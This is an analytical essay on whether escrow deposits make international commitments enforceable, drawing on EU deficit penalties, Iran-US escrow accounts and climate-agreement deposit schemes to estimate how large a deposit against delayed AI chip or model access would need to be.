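Fines, and the interest that the Commission earned on the second type of deposit, would go to the euro countries' rescue fund. The Commission therefore has little motive to contrive a breach and keep the deposit, as Williamson worried a holder might. In practice, it has instead been reluctant to penalize countries that break the rules.

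### Reverse majority voting

The 2011 regulation also changed how the Council votes on these deposits and fines. Once the Commission recommends one, it takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days. Only euro countries vote, and the country facing the penalty is excluded, so 20 of the 21 would vote. If they split evenly, the penalty would fail under an ordinary vote but stand under this rule.

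This made it much harder for a state to avoid a penalty by winning support in the Council. But the rule covers only the penalty. The treaty requires an ordinary majority for the earlier findings that a deficit is excessive and that the state has done too little about it, and a regulation cannot change the treaty. Most EU governments promised in a separate 2012 treaty, the Fiscal Compact, that the euro members among them would back the Commission at those steps too in deficit cases, unless a qualified majority was against. The reverse rule also applies only after the Commission makes a recommendation, and the Commission can recommend reducing the penalty to zero.

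### France and Germany in 2003

Germany and France, the two largest euro economies, tested the original rules within five years of the currency's launch. Both exceeded the 3 percent deficit limit in 2002 and were going to exceed it again. In the autumn of 2003 the Commission asked the Council to find that they had done too little to cut their deficits and to give them formal notice to do so, the last step before a deposit.

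On 25 November the ministers failed to reach the necessary majority. They instead put both procedures on hold and accepted promises of future cuts. Germany and France could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own. Other ministers had to consider that they might need the same favour one day.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedures on hold, because the treaty did not let them create their own alternative to its rules. But the Court also held that it could not review their failure to adopt the decisions the Commission had recommended, so it could not make them vote for a penalty. The governments loosened the rules the following year.

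There were reasonable economic arguments for leniency. Germany's economy was stagnating, and steep cuts might have deepened the slump and reduced tax revenue. Germany and France both got their deficits below 3 percent a few years later, once growth had picked up. But Germany had demanded automatic penalties when it expected other countries to pay them. Its conduct in 2003 suggests that a government's support for a deposit scheme does not reliably predict how it will behave when it has to pay.

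### Spain and Portugal in 2016

Reverse voting was in force by the time Spain and Portugal were nearly fined. In July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action, which obliged the Commission to recommend a fine within 20 days. A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have been a little over €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal.

Both governments used their right to ask for a reduction, and the Commission recommended cancelling the fines altogether (Xinhua, 2026). It cited difficult economic conditions, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply in future. The Council agreed in August. Under the reverse rule, ministers who still wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the recommendation.

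About one Spanish worker in five was unemployed at the time, and a fine would have added to the deficit it was meant to reduce. Britain had also just voted to leave the EU, and few people in Brussels wanted to give voters elsewhere another grievance. These are sensible reasons, but similar ones will exist in almost every case, because governments usually run excessive deficits when their economies or politics are in trouble. The Commission also seems to have treated some states more gently than others. That May its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said it was patient with French deficits "because it is France".

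No state appears ever to have lodged one of these deposits. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), citing a 2020 review, acknowledged that the Commission and the Council had been reluctant to impose financial sanctions, and that the Commission had refrained from proposing them even after reverse voting made them easier to adopt. Because the Council can demand a deposit only on the Commission's recommendation, this effectively rules out any deposit up to 2020. The EU then relaxed its deficit rules during the pandemic, and nothing suggests that it has demanded a deposit since.

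### Fines for false statistics

Spain and Austria did pay fines under the 2011 regulation, but for misreporting their figures. The Commission opened an investigation into Spain on 11 July 2014, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation. The regional government of Valencia had failed for years to record some of its health spending. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million. Spain challenged the fine in the Court of Justice and lost. In 2018 the Council fined Austria about €27 million because authorities in the state of Salzburg had misreported its debts.

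Reverse voting did not apply to these fines. The regulation requires an ordinary Council decision, after an investigation in which the Commission can inspect the accounts and the accused state can answer the charges. The Court can cancel, lower or raise the fine. Ministers approved these fines even though they needed a majority in favour, while the penalties under the tougher reverse voting rule went unused.

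Much of the reason is probably that one question is easier to settle than the other. Investigators can establish whether an official left hospital bills out of the accounts, and the recession that year doesn't change the answer. Whether a government has taken "effective action" against its deficit depends on what it could have done and how much its voters would accept. An access deposit would be safer if forfeiture depended on the date the chips arrived rather than on whether the supplier state had made a reasonable effort to send them.

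The comparison is imperfect, though, because Spain's fine was less than 1 percent of the maximum the regulation allowed, and in both cases a regional authority was mainly at fault. Ministers might have been less willing to fine a national government €2 billion, however clear the facts.

### Did the threat change budgets?

A penalty may deter overspending even if it is never imposed, and Italy is probably the best example. In October 2018 the Commission rejected Italy's draft budget, which planned a deficit of 2.4 percent of GDP, and prepared to open a procedure over the country's debt. In December the government cut the planned deficit to about 2 percent, and the Commission dropped the matter. Yet investors had also been demanding higher interest on Italian bonds that autumn, which put pressure on the government without requiring a Council vote.

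In its 2025 proposal, the Commission said that governments had done little in response to its follow-up letters on draft budgets, but that the existence of the annual reviews had encouraged them to consider the rules when they drew up their budgets. This is the Commission's assessment of its own work, and it is evidence for the value of scrutiny more than of deposits. Portugal and Spain brought their deficits under 3 percent by 2016 and 2018 respectively, after the Commission had let them off without a fine. This suggests that they did not need to be fined to act, though they may have feared that the next decision would be less generous.

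### Smaller penalties and the Bulgarian case

By 2022 the Commission had concluded that the penalties were too large to use, and it proposed lowering them. The April 2024 reform lowered the fines at the end of the procedure, which had started at 0.2 percent of GDP and risen with the size of the deficit. A state now pays at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until it satisfies the Council that it has acted.

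The interest-bearing deposit is obsolete because the reform abolished the procedure that could trigger it. In October 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the non-interest-bearing deposit as well and revising the fine for a state that takes no effective action. The treaty would still allow the Council to demand a deposit under paragraph 11.

Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, was the first test of the smaller fines. The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) reported that the Commission expected a deficit of 4.1 percent of GDP that year. The Council opened an excessive deficit procedure in July, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Finanzminister billigen Defizitverfahren gegen Bulgarien* (2026). By November the forecast was 5 percent, and on 24 November the Commission said it would ask the finance ministers to approve a fine. Xinhua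 quoted the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, as saying that the fine could reach 0.02 percent of GDP. That ceiling presumably comes from the revision proposed in 2025. Xinhua also reported that EU rules allow a further fine every six months until the ministers find that the state has taken effective action.

BlackSeaNews' *ЄС може накласти штраф до 23 млн євро на Болгарію*, relaying a Politico report, put the maximum fine at €23 million, which implies a Bulgarian GDP of about €115 billion. The table shows the amounts for Bulgaria and France at each rate.

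| Penalty | France | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent of GDP (deposit or fine, 2011 regulation) | €6 billion | €230 million |
| 0.05 percent for six months (ceiling since 2024 for ignoring a notice) | €1.5 billion | €58 million |
| 0.02 percent (ceiling given in Bulgaria's case) | €600 million | €23 million |

Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, unintentionally supported the Commission's reasoning. In The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026), he said that the old fines had been so large that they were never imposed, whereas the new one was "symbolic" in financial terms. He was more concerned about the damage to Bulgaria's reputation. A deficit of 5 percent exceeds the limit by about €2.3 billion. The maximum fine would be around 1 percent of that excess, or €23 million, and no finance minister would cut €2.3 billion merely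 to avoid it.

Radev also called the fine unfair, saying that other countries with excessive deficits were failing to reduce them. The Commission had nine other procedures open. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) lists eight as in abeyance, including those against France and Italy, whose 2027 budget plans the Commission judged compliant. The ninth was against Hungary, which in the Commission's view had also taken no effective action. But Hungary does not use the euro, so the 2011 regulation does not apply to it.

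That weakens the Commission's reply to another Bulgarian complaint. In The Sofia Globe's *Proposal to fine Bulgaria has no connection to introduction of the euro* (2026), the Commission pointed out that any EU member can face a deficit procedure. This is true, but Bulgaria could not have faced this fine a year earlier, before it joined the euro. The charge of favouritism is harder to judge. France may have escaped because it was keeping to the path the Council had set, and the rules require the Council to suspend a procedure in that case. Still, if the ministers approve the fine, Bulgaria will be the first euro country to pay one for its deficit, and it is small, new to the euro and has few means of retaliating.

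Even the size of the deficit was open to argument. For 2025, Bulgaria reported 3.1 percent, the EU's statistics office 3.5 percent, and the Commission, by November 2026, about 4 percent. An exemption for defence spending had covered part of the overrun. Figures that depend on accounting rules and exemptions can leave room for dispute, as would an access deal that counted "equivalent" chips or excused delays for security reasons.

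### Asking for money after a breach

The EU was about as well placed as any group of states could be to make such deposits work, because its members accept a common court, share institutions and expect to deal with each other indefinitely. But the offending government kept the money until other politicians decided to ask for it, and by then its economy was usually weak, it was under pressure at home, and its partners needed its help with something else. Reverse voting made it easier for the Council to approve a deposit, but it moved the pressure to the Commission, which preferred not to request one.

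If an access deposit were demanded only after a missed delivery, the recipient state would face the same decision in worse conditions. It would be asking the United States for money during a dispute over chips, without a common court or a Council to back it. American officials would have to find the money and defend a payment that looked like an admission of fault. The recipient might not ask at all, for fear of jeopardizing the next shipment. If the deposit were paid in advance, the recipient would at least not have to ask.

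## What made some of these arrangements enforceable

A deposit is enforceable only if the money reaches whoever earned it, even after the party that stands to lose has changed its mind. Few of the seven cases tested this. In the 1981 hostage exchange and the 2014 instalments, both sides still wanted the deal when the payments fell due. The harder tests came when Iran no longer wanted to replenish the Security Account, when Iraq wanted its oil revenue back, and when the United States no longer wanted Iran to use the money in Qatar.

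The table applies the five questions from the opening section to each arrangement and adds the outcome. The Algiers Accords have two rows because the hostage escrow and the Security Account turned out so differently.

| Arrangement | Whose money? | Who held it? | Who certified the event? | Who bore the cost of delay? | Who could undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage escrow, 1981 | Iran's, already frozen | Bank of England, for Algeria's central bank | Algeria | Iran and the hostages | Either government, until the hostages left | Paid |
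| Security Account | Iran's, at first frozen, later new money | A Dutch settlement bank | The Claims Tribunal | American claimants | Iran, by not replenishing | Awards paid, minimum breached from 1992 |
| Prepayments for arms and uranium | Iran's | The Pentagon and a French borrower | Nobody | Iran | The supplier governments | Refunds after 36 and 12 years |
| Oil-for-Food | Iraq's | The UN, mostly at BNP | Overseers, border inspectors, Compensation Commission | Iraqi civilians and claimants | The Security Council, or Iraq by not exporting | Paid, despite fraud and smuggling |
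| Lockerbie escrow | Libya's | Bank for International Settlements | Public acts of the UN and the United States | The families | Libya, after a missed deadline | 80 percent paid, the rest under a new deal |
| Interim deal and JCPOA | Iran's, already frozen | Foreign banks under American pressure | The IAEA, then the six powers | Iran | The United States | Released, until the withdrawal of 2018 |
| Qatar accounts | Iran's, already frozen | Qatari banks | Nobody | Iran | The United States | No known payment |
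| EU deposits | The offending state's | European Commission | Commission and Council | Other euro countries | The Council | Apparently never lodged |

Seven hand-picked cases cannot establish what causes a government to comply. Four concern Iran, and the United States was involved in six. None covers governments that discussed an escrow and then abandoned the idea. The features also often occur together, so comparing cases rarely isolates the effect of one. The better evidence comes from within a single case, where the same governments faced two different rules.

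### What each feature contributed

When an unwilling government had to pay a large sum, as with the awards against Iran and the compensation that the UN deducted from Saddam Hussein's oil revenue, the money came from an account it could no longer touch. Governments that still had the money mostly kept it. Iran stopped replenishing its account in 1992, and no euro country appears ever to have lodged a deficit deposit. Libya was an exception, sending $2.7 billion to Basel by agreement. But it presumably expected to gain more from the end of sanctions, and it could take back what was left if the sanctions stayed. Putting money out of the owner's reach did not ensure that the right party would get it, as with the arms trust fund and the Qatar accounts, which Iran could not touch.

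The holder's neutrality mattered less than one might expect. In 2014 Iran's money was transferred even though the banks holding it feared American penalties, while Qatar was acceptable to both sides but could not pay without American consent. A neutral holder does prevent one party from using the money or choosing when to return it, as the American and French governments could with Iran's prepayments. The 1981 banking contract also protected the holders. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal recorded that its decisions could not bind the escrow agent or the Settlement Bank if they harmed either one's rights under the contract, which probably made the role easier to accept.

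Whether the condition was a plain fact better matches the results. Under the same EU regulation, ministers fined two countries for false statistics but waived the fines for excessive deficits, which would have been much larger. The Islamabad memorandum did not make the release of Iran's money depend on a plain fact that someone could certify. Pakistan Today's *US releases Islamabad MoU text with Iran* (2026) quoted a senior American official who called the agreement "a dial" that the United States would use to increase sanctions relief as Iran's behaviour improved.

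Published copies of the memorandum place a full stop differently in the paragraph on frozen funds, which changes its meaning. In Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments will agree on release procedures "upon the implementation" of the memorandum. In Aaj News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US*, those words belong to the previous sentence, so the money becomes available upon implementation. A clearer text would have helped, but clarity alone does not ensure payment. Iran did not pay after the Settlement Bank reported the Security Account's balance to the cent in November 1992.

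The clearest difference between the arrangements that succeeded and those that failed is whether payment required a new political decision. Once Algeria had certified the hostages' departure, or the Tribunal had issued an award, no government with a reason to keep the money had to approve the payment. Payment under the Lockerbie contract was nearly as automatic. The families received the first two tranches, and Libya recovered the last one just as reliably. Where officials had to decide again, as with the arms trust fund, the EU deposits and the Qatar accounts, they often found reasons not to act. The 2014 instalments also required new decisions, but each went Iran's way because the six powers wanted its nuclear freeze to continue.

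Paying in small stages probably helped the interim deal survive two extensions, because a nuclear freeze lasts for months. The hostage exchange could happen within a day, so it did not need stages. But staging cannot bring about the first payment. The reported American plan for the Qatar money was also phased, and the first phase never happened.

Only the Security Account came with a duty to top up, and that duty failed despite clear drafting. One arbitrator at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal wrote in a separate opinion that the duty was "patently clear" and that Iran had needed no ruling to recognize it. Iran objected mainly to the cost. It argued that the $500 million minimum had become a penalty, and that in other states' practice such security shrank as the debtor performed. The United States replied that the fund also kept Iran cooperating in the remaining cases. Both sides could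 have foreseen the problem, since the Tribunal had observed in 1986 that a substantial sum would be left over when its work ended. Iraq's compensation payments avoided this problem because they had no fixed minimum.

### Did power do the work?

A sceptic could say that the design added little. In most of these cases, a stronger state or the Security Council had already taken control of a weaker state's money, and the weaker state accepted whatever terms would get some of it back. On this view, the banks and certificates were formalities that worked while the United States wanted the money to move. No clause stopped the United States when it changed its mind in 2018, 2023 and July 2026.

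UN sanctions made oil companies pay into Iraq's escrow account, and American control over dollar payments kept Iran's revenue in Asia. Bargaining power also explains why the terms were so lopsided. Iran complained in Case A28 that the United States had provided no matching security, and said no other state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation. It also accused the United States of failing to enforce the Tribunal's awards against American nationals. In 1992 an American appeals court had refused to enforce an award against Avco, a manufacturer, and Iran had no fund in the United States from which to collect instead.

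But American power does not explain the history of the Security Account very well. If Iran paid only under pressure, it should have stopped replenishing the account soon after August 1981, when the United States released the last large block of frozen deposits. Iran kept replenishing it for about a decade, and by the time it stopped, American power had, if anything, grown. The design cannot explain the timing on its own either, because the text of the Accords had not changed. The cost to Iran of replenishing the account had probably changed, as the restricted interest ran short and the claims dwindled.

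The account's design explains which of its duties Iran was able to neglect. Awards could be paid from the account without any action by Iran, and Iran told the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that every award had been paid fully and immediately, before and after November 1992. Restoring the account's minimum balance required a transfer from Iran's central bank, and in September 2004 the Tribunal found that Iran had still not made it. The balance of power between the two governments was the same for both duties, so it cannot explain the difference.

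The comparison is weaker because Iran might have paid the awards even without the escrow account. It accepted that it owed them and objected only to leaving so much money idle. Still, the account meant that American claimants did not have to rely on Iran's willingness to pay.

Britain's dispute with Albania also suggests that power alone is not enough to enforce a claim. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain for the deaths and damage that mines had caused aboard British warships in the Corfu Channel. Albania did not pay. Britain, the United States and France controlled gold that Albania claimed, and they proposed using it to pay the judgment. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2016), the Court declined to decide a second case about the gold, and the two countries settled only in 1992. Britain was much the stronger state and had both a judgment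 and shared control of the gold, but it still waited 43 years, at least partly because nobody had agreed beforehand on who would get the gold and when.

The evidence better fits a subtler argument about power, that Iran tended to get its money while it still had something to withhold. In January 1981 it had the hostages, and in 2014 it had a nuclear programme that it could expand. In September 2023 it gave up five prisoners, and within a month it had lost the use of the $6 billion. The 2016 settlement fits less well, because the prospect of a Tribunal ruling probably mattered at least as much as the prisoners. If this argument is right, a good design should mainly preserve each side's leverage until the other has met its obligations, or make the payment certain enough that leverage no longer matters.

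### Iran's money in 2014 and 2026

In both the interim deal and the Islamabad memorandum, the money was Iranian oil revenue held in foreign banks. Both times, the United States had the final say and could punish a bank that paid without permission. The first instalment under the interim deal was released on schedule in 2014. In August 2026, Iran's central bank governor said that no money had been released under the memorandum.

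Negotiators agreed on the interim deal on 24 November 2013, then spent eight weeks settling the details before it took effect. The two presidents signed the 2026 memorandum with many such details still missing. Gibson Dunn's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) described it as a political framework whose central promises would need substantial further action by the American government. Jeremy Paner, a sanctions lawyer, thought the text made clear that the government's sanctions experts had not been involved. In Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Explains Limits on Iran’s Access to Frozen Assets*, he said that unfreezing the money with even moderate care could take six months and would go "transaction-by-transaction, bank-by-bank".

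The memorandum allowed 60 days for the whole negotiation, but Trump declared the agreement over after 20. By then the holder's instructions had apparently not changed. On 30 June Qatar said the $6 billion was still subject to the 2023 agreement and was for humanitarian goods, according to Sky News Arabia's *6 مليارات دولار.. قطر تكشف مصير أموال إيرانية مجمدة*.

The unfinished design therefore explains fairly well why no money moved in the first three weeks. It does not explain the agreement's collapse well, because a payment schedule would not have settled the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. Governments may also need some trust before they can write such a schedule, in which case the gaps in the memorandum resulted partly from the same hostility that ended the agreement.

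### No powerful state forfeited a deposit

No powerful state forfeited a deposit in any of the seven cases. The United States never posted one. France and Germany halted the EU procedure in 2003 before it reached the deposit stage. Spain and Austria paid small fines, but neither had lodged a deposit beforehand.

The closest equivalent is the $1.3 billion of taxpayers' money that the United States paid Iran in interest in 2016. But American officials negotiated that sum to avoid a larger award, and no bank handed it over automatically when a deadline passed.

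Powerful governments may refuse to let outsiders take their money, or weaker states may rarely have had enough to offer in return. Iran, for instance, was bargaining mainly for its own frozen assets in 1981. The cases don't show which explanation is right. A powerful state might agree to an access deposit and resist only when it was about to lose the money, much as France and Germany did with the EU's penalties. The accounts that held Iranian and Iraqi money show how to pay out funds over their owner's objections, but not that a powerful state would put its own money in such an account.

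A court ruling is a poor substitute for a deposit when the promise has a time limit. In its second decision on the Security Account, the Tribunal cited an arbitration over the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship that French agents sank in New Zealand in 1985. France had agreed to confine two agents to the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but let them return to Paris early and kept them there. In April 1990 the arbitrators found that France had been in continuous breach, but they could not order France to send the agents back because its obligation had expired the previous July. A supplier state could benefit from delay in the same way, since an order to deliver last year's chips may be worth little by the time a court issues it, whereas a deposit already held by a third party could still be forfeited.

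## How large a deposit against delayed AI access would have to be

A deposit deters delay only if the supplier state expects to lose more by delivering late than it would gain. The deposit's size should therefore depend on how much the supplier would gain from delay and how likely the supplier is to forfeit the deposit. Nobody knows either number for a real access deal, so the amounts here are illustrations.

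### The basic condition

Suppose the supplier forfeits a fixed sum for every month that access is late. Three quantities matter:

- *g* is what one month of delay is worth to the supplier, in dollars.
- *q* is the probability that a late month actually leads to forfeiture.
- *s* is the sum the supplier forfeits for that month.

The probability is below 1 because the certifier may believe a false excuse, a government may block the payment, or the recipient may drop the matter to protect its next shipment. A supplier that delays for a month gains *g* and loses *s* with probability *q*, so on average it comes out ahead by *g* − *qs*. Delay stops paying when that figure is negative, which means that

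*s* > *g*/*q*

The table assumes that *q* is 0.6 and that the deposit has to cover 12 months of delay. The figures are break-even points, so an effective deposit would have to be somewhat larger.

| Value of a month's delay (*g*) | Loss per late month (*s*) | Deposit for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $33 million | $0.4 billion |
| $200 million | $333 million | $4 billion |
| $2 billion | $3.3 billion | $40 billion |

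If the negotiators misjudge *g* by a factor of ten, the deposit will be wrong by the same factor. The deposit also depends on the probability *q*. In the middle row, raising *q* to 0.9 would cut the deposit to $2.7 billion, while lowering it to 0.3 would raise the deposit to $8 billion. A reliable certifier could reduce the deposit by much more than it costs.

Certifiers can also wrongly find that an on-time supplier was late. If an on-time supplier had a 10 percent chance of forfeiting, delay would raise its risk only from 10 to 60 percent. The monthly sum would then have to exceed $200 million divided by 0.5, or $400 million. Honest suppliers would dislike the larger deposit because they would lose more when the certifier got it wrong.

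The formula wrongly treats the supplier state as a single decision-maker. In 2016 the Judgment Fund paid the interest on Iran's arms money, although the Pentagon had made the promise. If the department that withholds export licences cared only half as much about the Treasury's money as about its own goals, the deposit would have to double.

Williamson based the size of his hostage on the other party's loss, which gives a different answer. If a month's delay cost the recipient $100 million, a $167 million deposit with a 0.6 probability of forfeiture would compensate it on average. But a supplier that gained $200 million from the delay would still choose to delay. An economist might accept that outcome, since the supplier gains more than the recipient loses. A recipient that needs the chips more than the money would want the larger deposit needed to deter the delay.

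### When the deposit runs out

Suppose that *s* in the middle row is $350 million, a little above the minimum, and that each month's instalment goes either to the recipient or back to the supplier. Each of the first 12 late months then costs the supplier an expected $210 million and brings it $200 million, so after a year it is $120 million worse off. The account is then empty, so the thirteenth month brings the supplier another $200 million at no cost and leaves it $80 million ahead. A deposit of this size would deter a delay of six months but not one of two years.

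To deter a two-year delay, the deposit would have to cover 24 months, at a cost of at least $8 billion. No finite sum can deter an endless delay if each month stays equally valuable. A cheaper improvement would be to keep unforfeited instalments in the account to cover later months. With *q* at 0.6, twelve instalments would then last 20 months on average. A duty to top up the account would help in theory, but Iran's failure to restore the Security Account's minimum balance suggests that such a duty may be unreliable.

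In practice, the deposit only has to last until the recipient can respond to the delay in another way, such as by cancelling its own investments or buying from another supplier. An agreement could give the recipient the right to do so in the month the money runs out.

If a certifier accepts a security excuse in January, it will probably accept the same excuse in February. A supplier that learns this might lower its estimated chance of forfeiting from 60 percent to 10, and only a monthly loss of more than $2 billion would still deter it from delaying access.

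### The cost of a late ruling

Arbitration weakens a deposit if the supplier keeps earning interest on the money while the arbitrators deliberate. At 5 percent interest a year, a loss three years from now is worth about 14 percent less today. To make up for this, *s* would have to rise from $333 million to $386 million, and the 12-month deposit from $4 billion to $4.6 billion. If the ruling took seven years, about as long as the first decision in Case A28, the 12-month deposit would have to be $5.6 billion.

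The agreement could remove this effect by making the interest follow the principal, so that a supplier that lost the case would lose both. It could do little about elections, because a president with two years left in office has little to fear from a ruling due in three, however large the deposit. The recipient would also have neither chips nor compensation until the ruling.

### What a month of delay is worth

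Chip prices give a rough commercial figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of publications by a group that studies trends in AI, puts the cost of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 35,000 chips that G42 got permission to buy in November 2025 would cost $1.4 billion, or about $29 million a month over four years of use. By the same calculation, one year's shipment of 500,000 chips under the reported draft agreement would cost about $417 million a month. The first two rows of the table are therefore plausible for commercial gains.

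This probably overstates what the government itself gains. An American company that got the chips instead would have to pay for them, and Nvidia would make a sale either way. But demand still exceeds supply, so some buyers would value the chips well above their price. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At over $3 billion a month, that company alone could easily use G42's chips.

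Access to a particular model loses value much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents.

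The price falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly be able to charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology bring the price down. They also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

Suppose that delaying access to a new model is worth $200 million a month at first, and that this value falls as fast as the price, by 66 percent a quarter. It would be $68 million a month in the second quarter, $23 million in the third and $8 million in the fourth. The gain from a full year's delay would be about $900 million, and the deposit would have to be $1.5 billion instead of $4 billion. Two-thirds of it should cover the first three months. But the smaller deposit is enough only if the supplier promises one specific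 model. If it promises its best model at any time, each new release restores the value of withholding access, and the deposit needed is closer to $4 billion.

Chips may also hold their value better than these prices suggest, because some of the fall in price presumably comes from more efficient models, which get more useful work out of chips already installed.

### How soon the recipient can find a substitute

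A recipient waiting for a model can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days these models took to match the scores of proprietary models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a state that has promised Washington it will avoid Chinese technology.

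Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of abilities, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide to what a recipient would miss.

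If withholding a model matters only until an open-weight model catches up, the deposit could cover three to ten months instead of twelve. At $200 million a month and a *q* of 0.6, the deposit would be between $1 billion and $3.3 billion. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) gives a reason to prefer the higher figure. He argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because the companies' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A recipient using a substitute could therefore get equal quality and still pay more for it.

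Downloading a model doesn't help a state that lacks the chips to run it, and the alternatives to withheld chips are weaker than the alternatives to a withheld model. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, had only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. A deposit against late chip deliveries would therefore have to last longer than one against late access to a model.

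An agreement could keep up with some of these changes by setting *s* each month as a multiple of the market price for renting the promised chips. The deposit would need a margin in case that price rose. Setting *s* this way would track the commercial value of delay but not the strategic value, which has no market price.

### Gains that money may not offset

The strategic gains from delay, such as a longer lead or more bargaining power, can be far larger than the commercial ones. If holding back licences for a month secured another 1 percent of the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, it would bring in $14 billion. The benefit to the American economy would be a fraction of that, but it could still be many times the $200 million in the middle row.

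Strategic value can also change suddenly. Raschka made his comparison on a day of announcements about cryptography. If a new model can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, a government might value a few months of exclusive access at billions of dollars, and care much less once others have a similar model. The government would probably know about the discovery before the recipient did, so the recipient could not ask for a larger deposit in time.

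The United States could afford even the largest deposit in the table. Its GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so $40 billion is about 0.13 percent of GDP, less than the 0.2 percent that the EU could demand from euro members under its 2011 rules. But a government that believed the chips would reach a hostile army would not release them to save $40 billion, and most people would not want it to. A deposit is better suited to deterring delays with weaker motives, such as when a department is in no hurry or hopes for slightly better terms.

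A deposit that is too small for the strategic stakes could even make delay more respectable, because the supplier could say it had paid the agreed price for the extra months.

### Deposits in climate agreements

The closest formal research is about climate agreements, which also lack a court that can force a state to keep its word. Each state pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world benefits, so each would rather leave the cuts to others. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, proposed that every state pay a deposit before the cuts are due. If all pay, each gets its money back once it has made its cut. If any state refuses, all the deposits go back and no state is bound.

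Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, an earlier version, derived the size of deposit that each state would need:

*d* > (*a* − *b*)*c*

Here *d* is the deposit, *a* is what the state pays to cut one unit of emissions, *b* is the state's own benefit from that cut, and *c* is the number of units it promised to cut.

In a simple example, four states each promise to cut 100 units. Each unit costs $10 to cut and brings every state a benefit of $4. If all four comply, each pays $1,000, receives benefits of $1,600 and ends up $600 better off. But a state that cuts nothing while the other three comply pays nothing and receives $1,200. It gains $600 more by breaking its promise than by keeping it, so a deposit of more than $600 removes the incentive to break it.

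That $600 corresponds to *g*, but covers the whole promise instead of one month. Gerber and Wichardt assumed that a state would always lose its deposit if it broke its promise, so *q* was 1. If *q* were 0.6, the deposit would have to exceed $1,000. In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) later considered how imperfect monitoring, uncertainty and reputation affect such a scheme.

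The refund rule makes it safe to pay first, because a state that pays while another refuses loses nothing except any fee for running the scheme. But if two or more states refuse, none of them can start the agreement by changing its mind alone, so the scheme can fail even if every state acts sensibly.

Cash is another limit, because a state has to fund the deposit and the cuts at the same time. In the example, it needs at least $1,600, of which it gets $600 back. Gerber and Wichardt suggested dividing a large promise into steps, so that the refund from one step could become the deposit for the next.

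A chip supplier could do the same. If it delivered in four equal batches, a $1 billion deposit could cover each batch in turn, instead of $4 billion covering all of them. But a supplier that stopped after the first batch would risk only $1 billion while withholding the other three batches. The recipient would have to hold back its own payments and construction to match.

Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, worked out a more practical version, with a two-country model and a numerical example involving the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe. Each state would make a deposit when it ratified the agreement and add to it every year until the period for the cuts began. A state that met its target would get everything back, while one that missed it would lose some or all of the money. *Effective climate agreement not likely*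 (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014) describes the refund as including interest.

They recommended a deposit at least equal to the full cost of the cuts, or $1,000 in the example with four states. This is more than the theoretical minimum because it does not subtract the state's own benefit from cutting. However, negotiators can estimate costs more easily than the value each state places on a cooler climate. An AI deal could similarly base the deposit on the market value of the promised chips and accept that it might be too large.

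Yearly deposits raise the same problem as topping up, since a state might stop paying. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre, 2013) proposes that a state that misses a payment forfeit some or all of what it has already paid. A state that withdraws from the agreement could also lose its deposit. Without such a rule, a state could leave with little or no penalty, as Canada did when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

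### Laboratory tests

In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a deposit scheme in a laboratory. Participants first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members then chose how much to contribute to a shared project, and those who kept their promise got their deposits back. If too few joined, those who had paid got an immediate refund, and everyone played an ordinary game of voluntary contributions.

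The group achieved nearly all of the possible gains when the agreement required everyone to join, but the deposits worked far less well, and sometimes did harm, when it could go ahead without some members. Someone who expects the others to go ahead without them can stay out, benefit from the agreement and risk no money.

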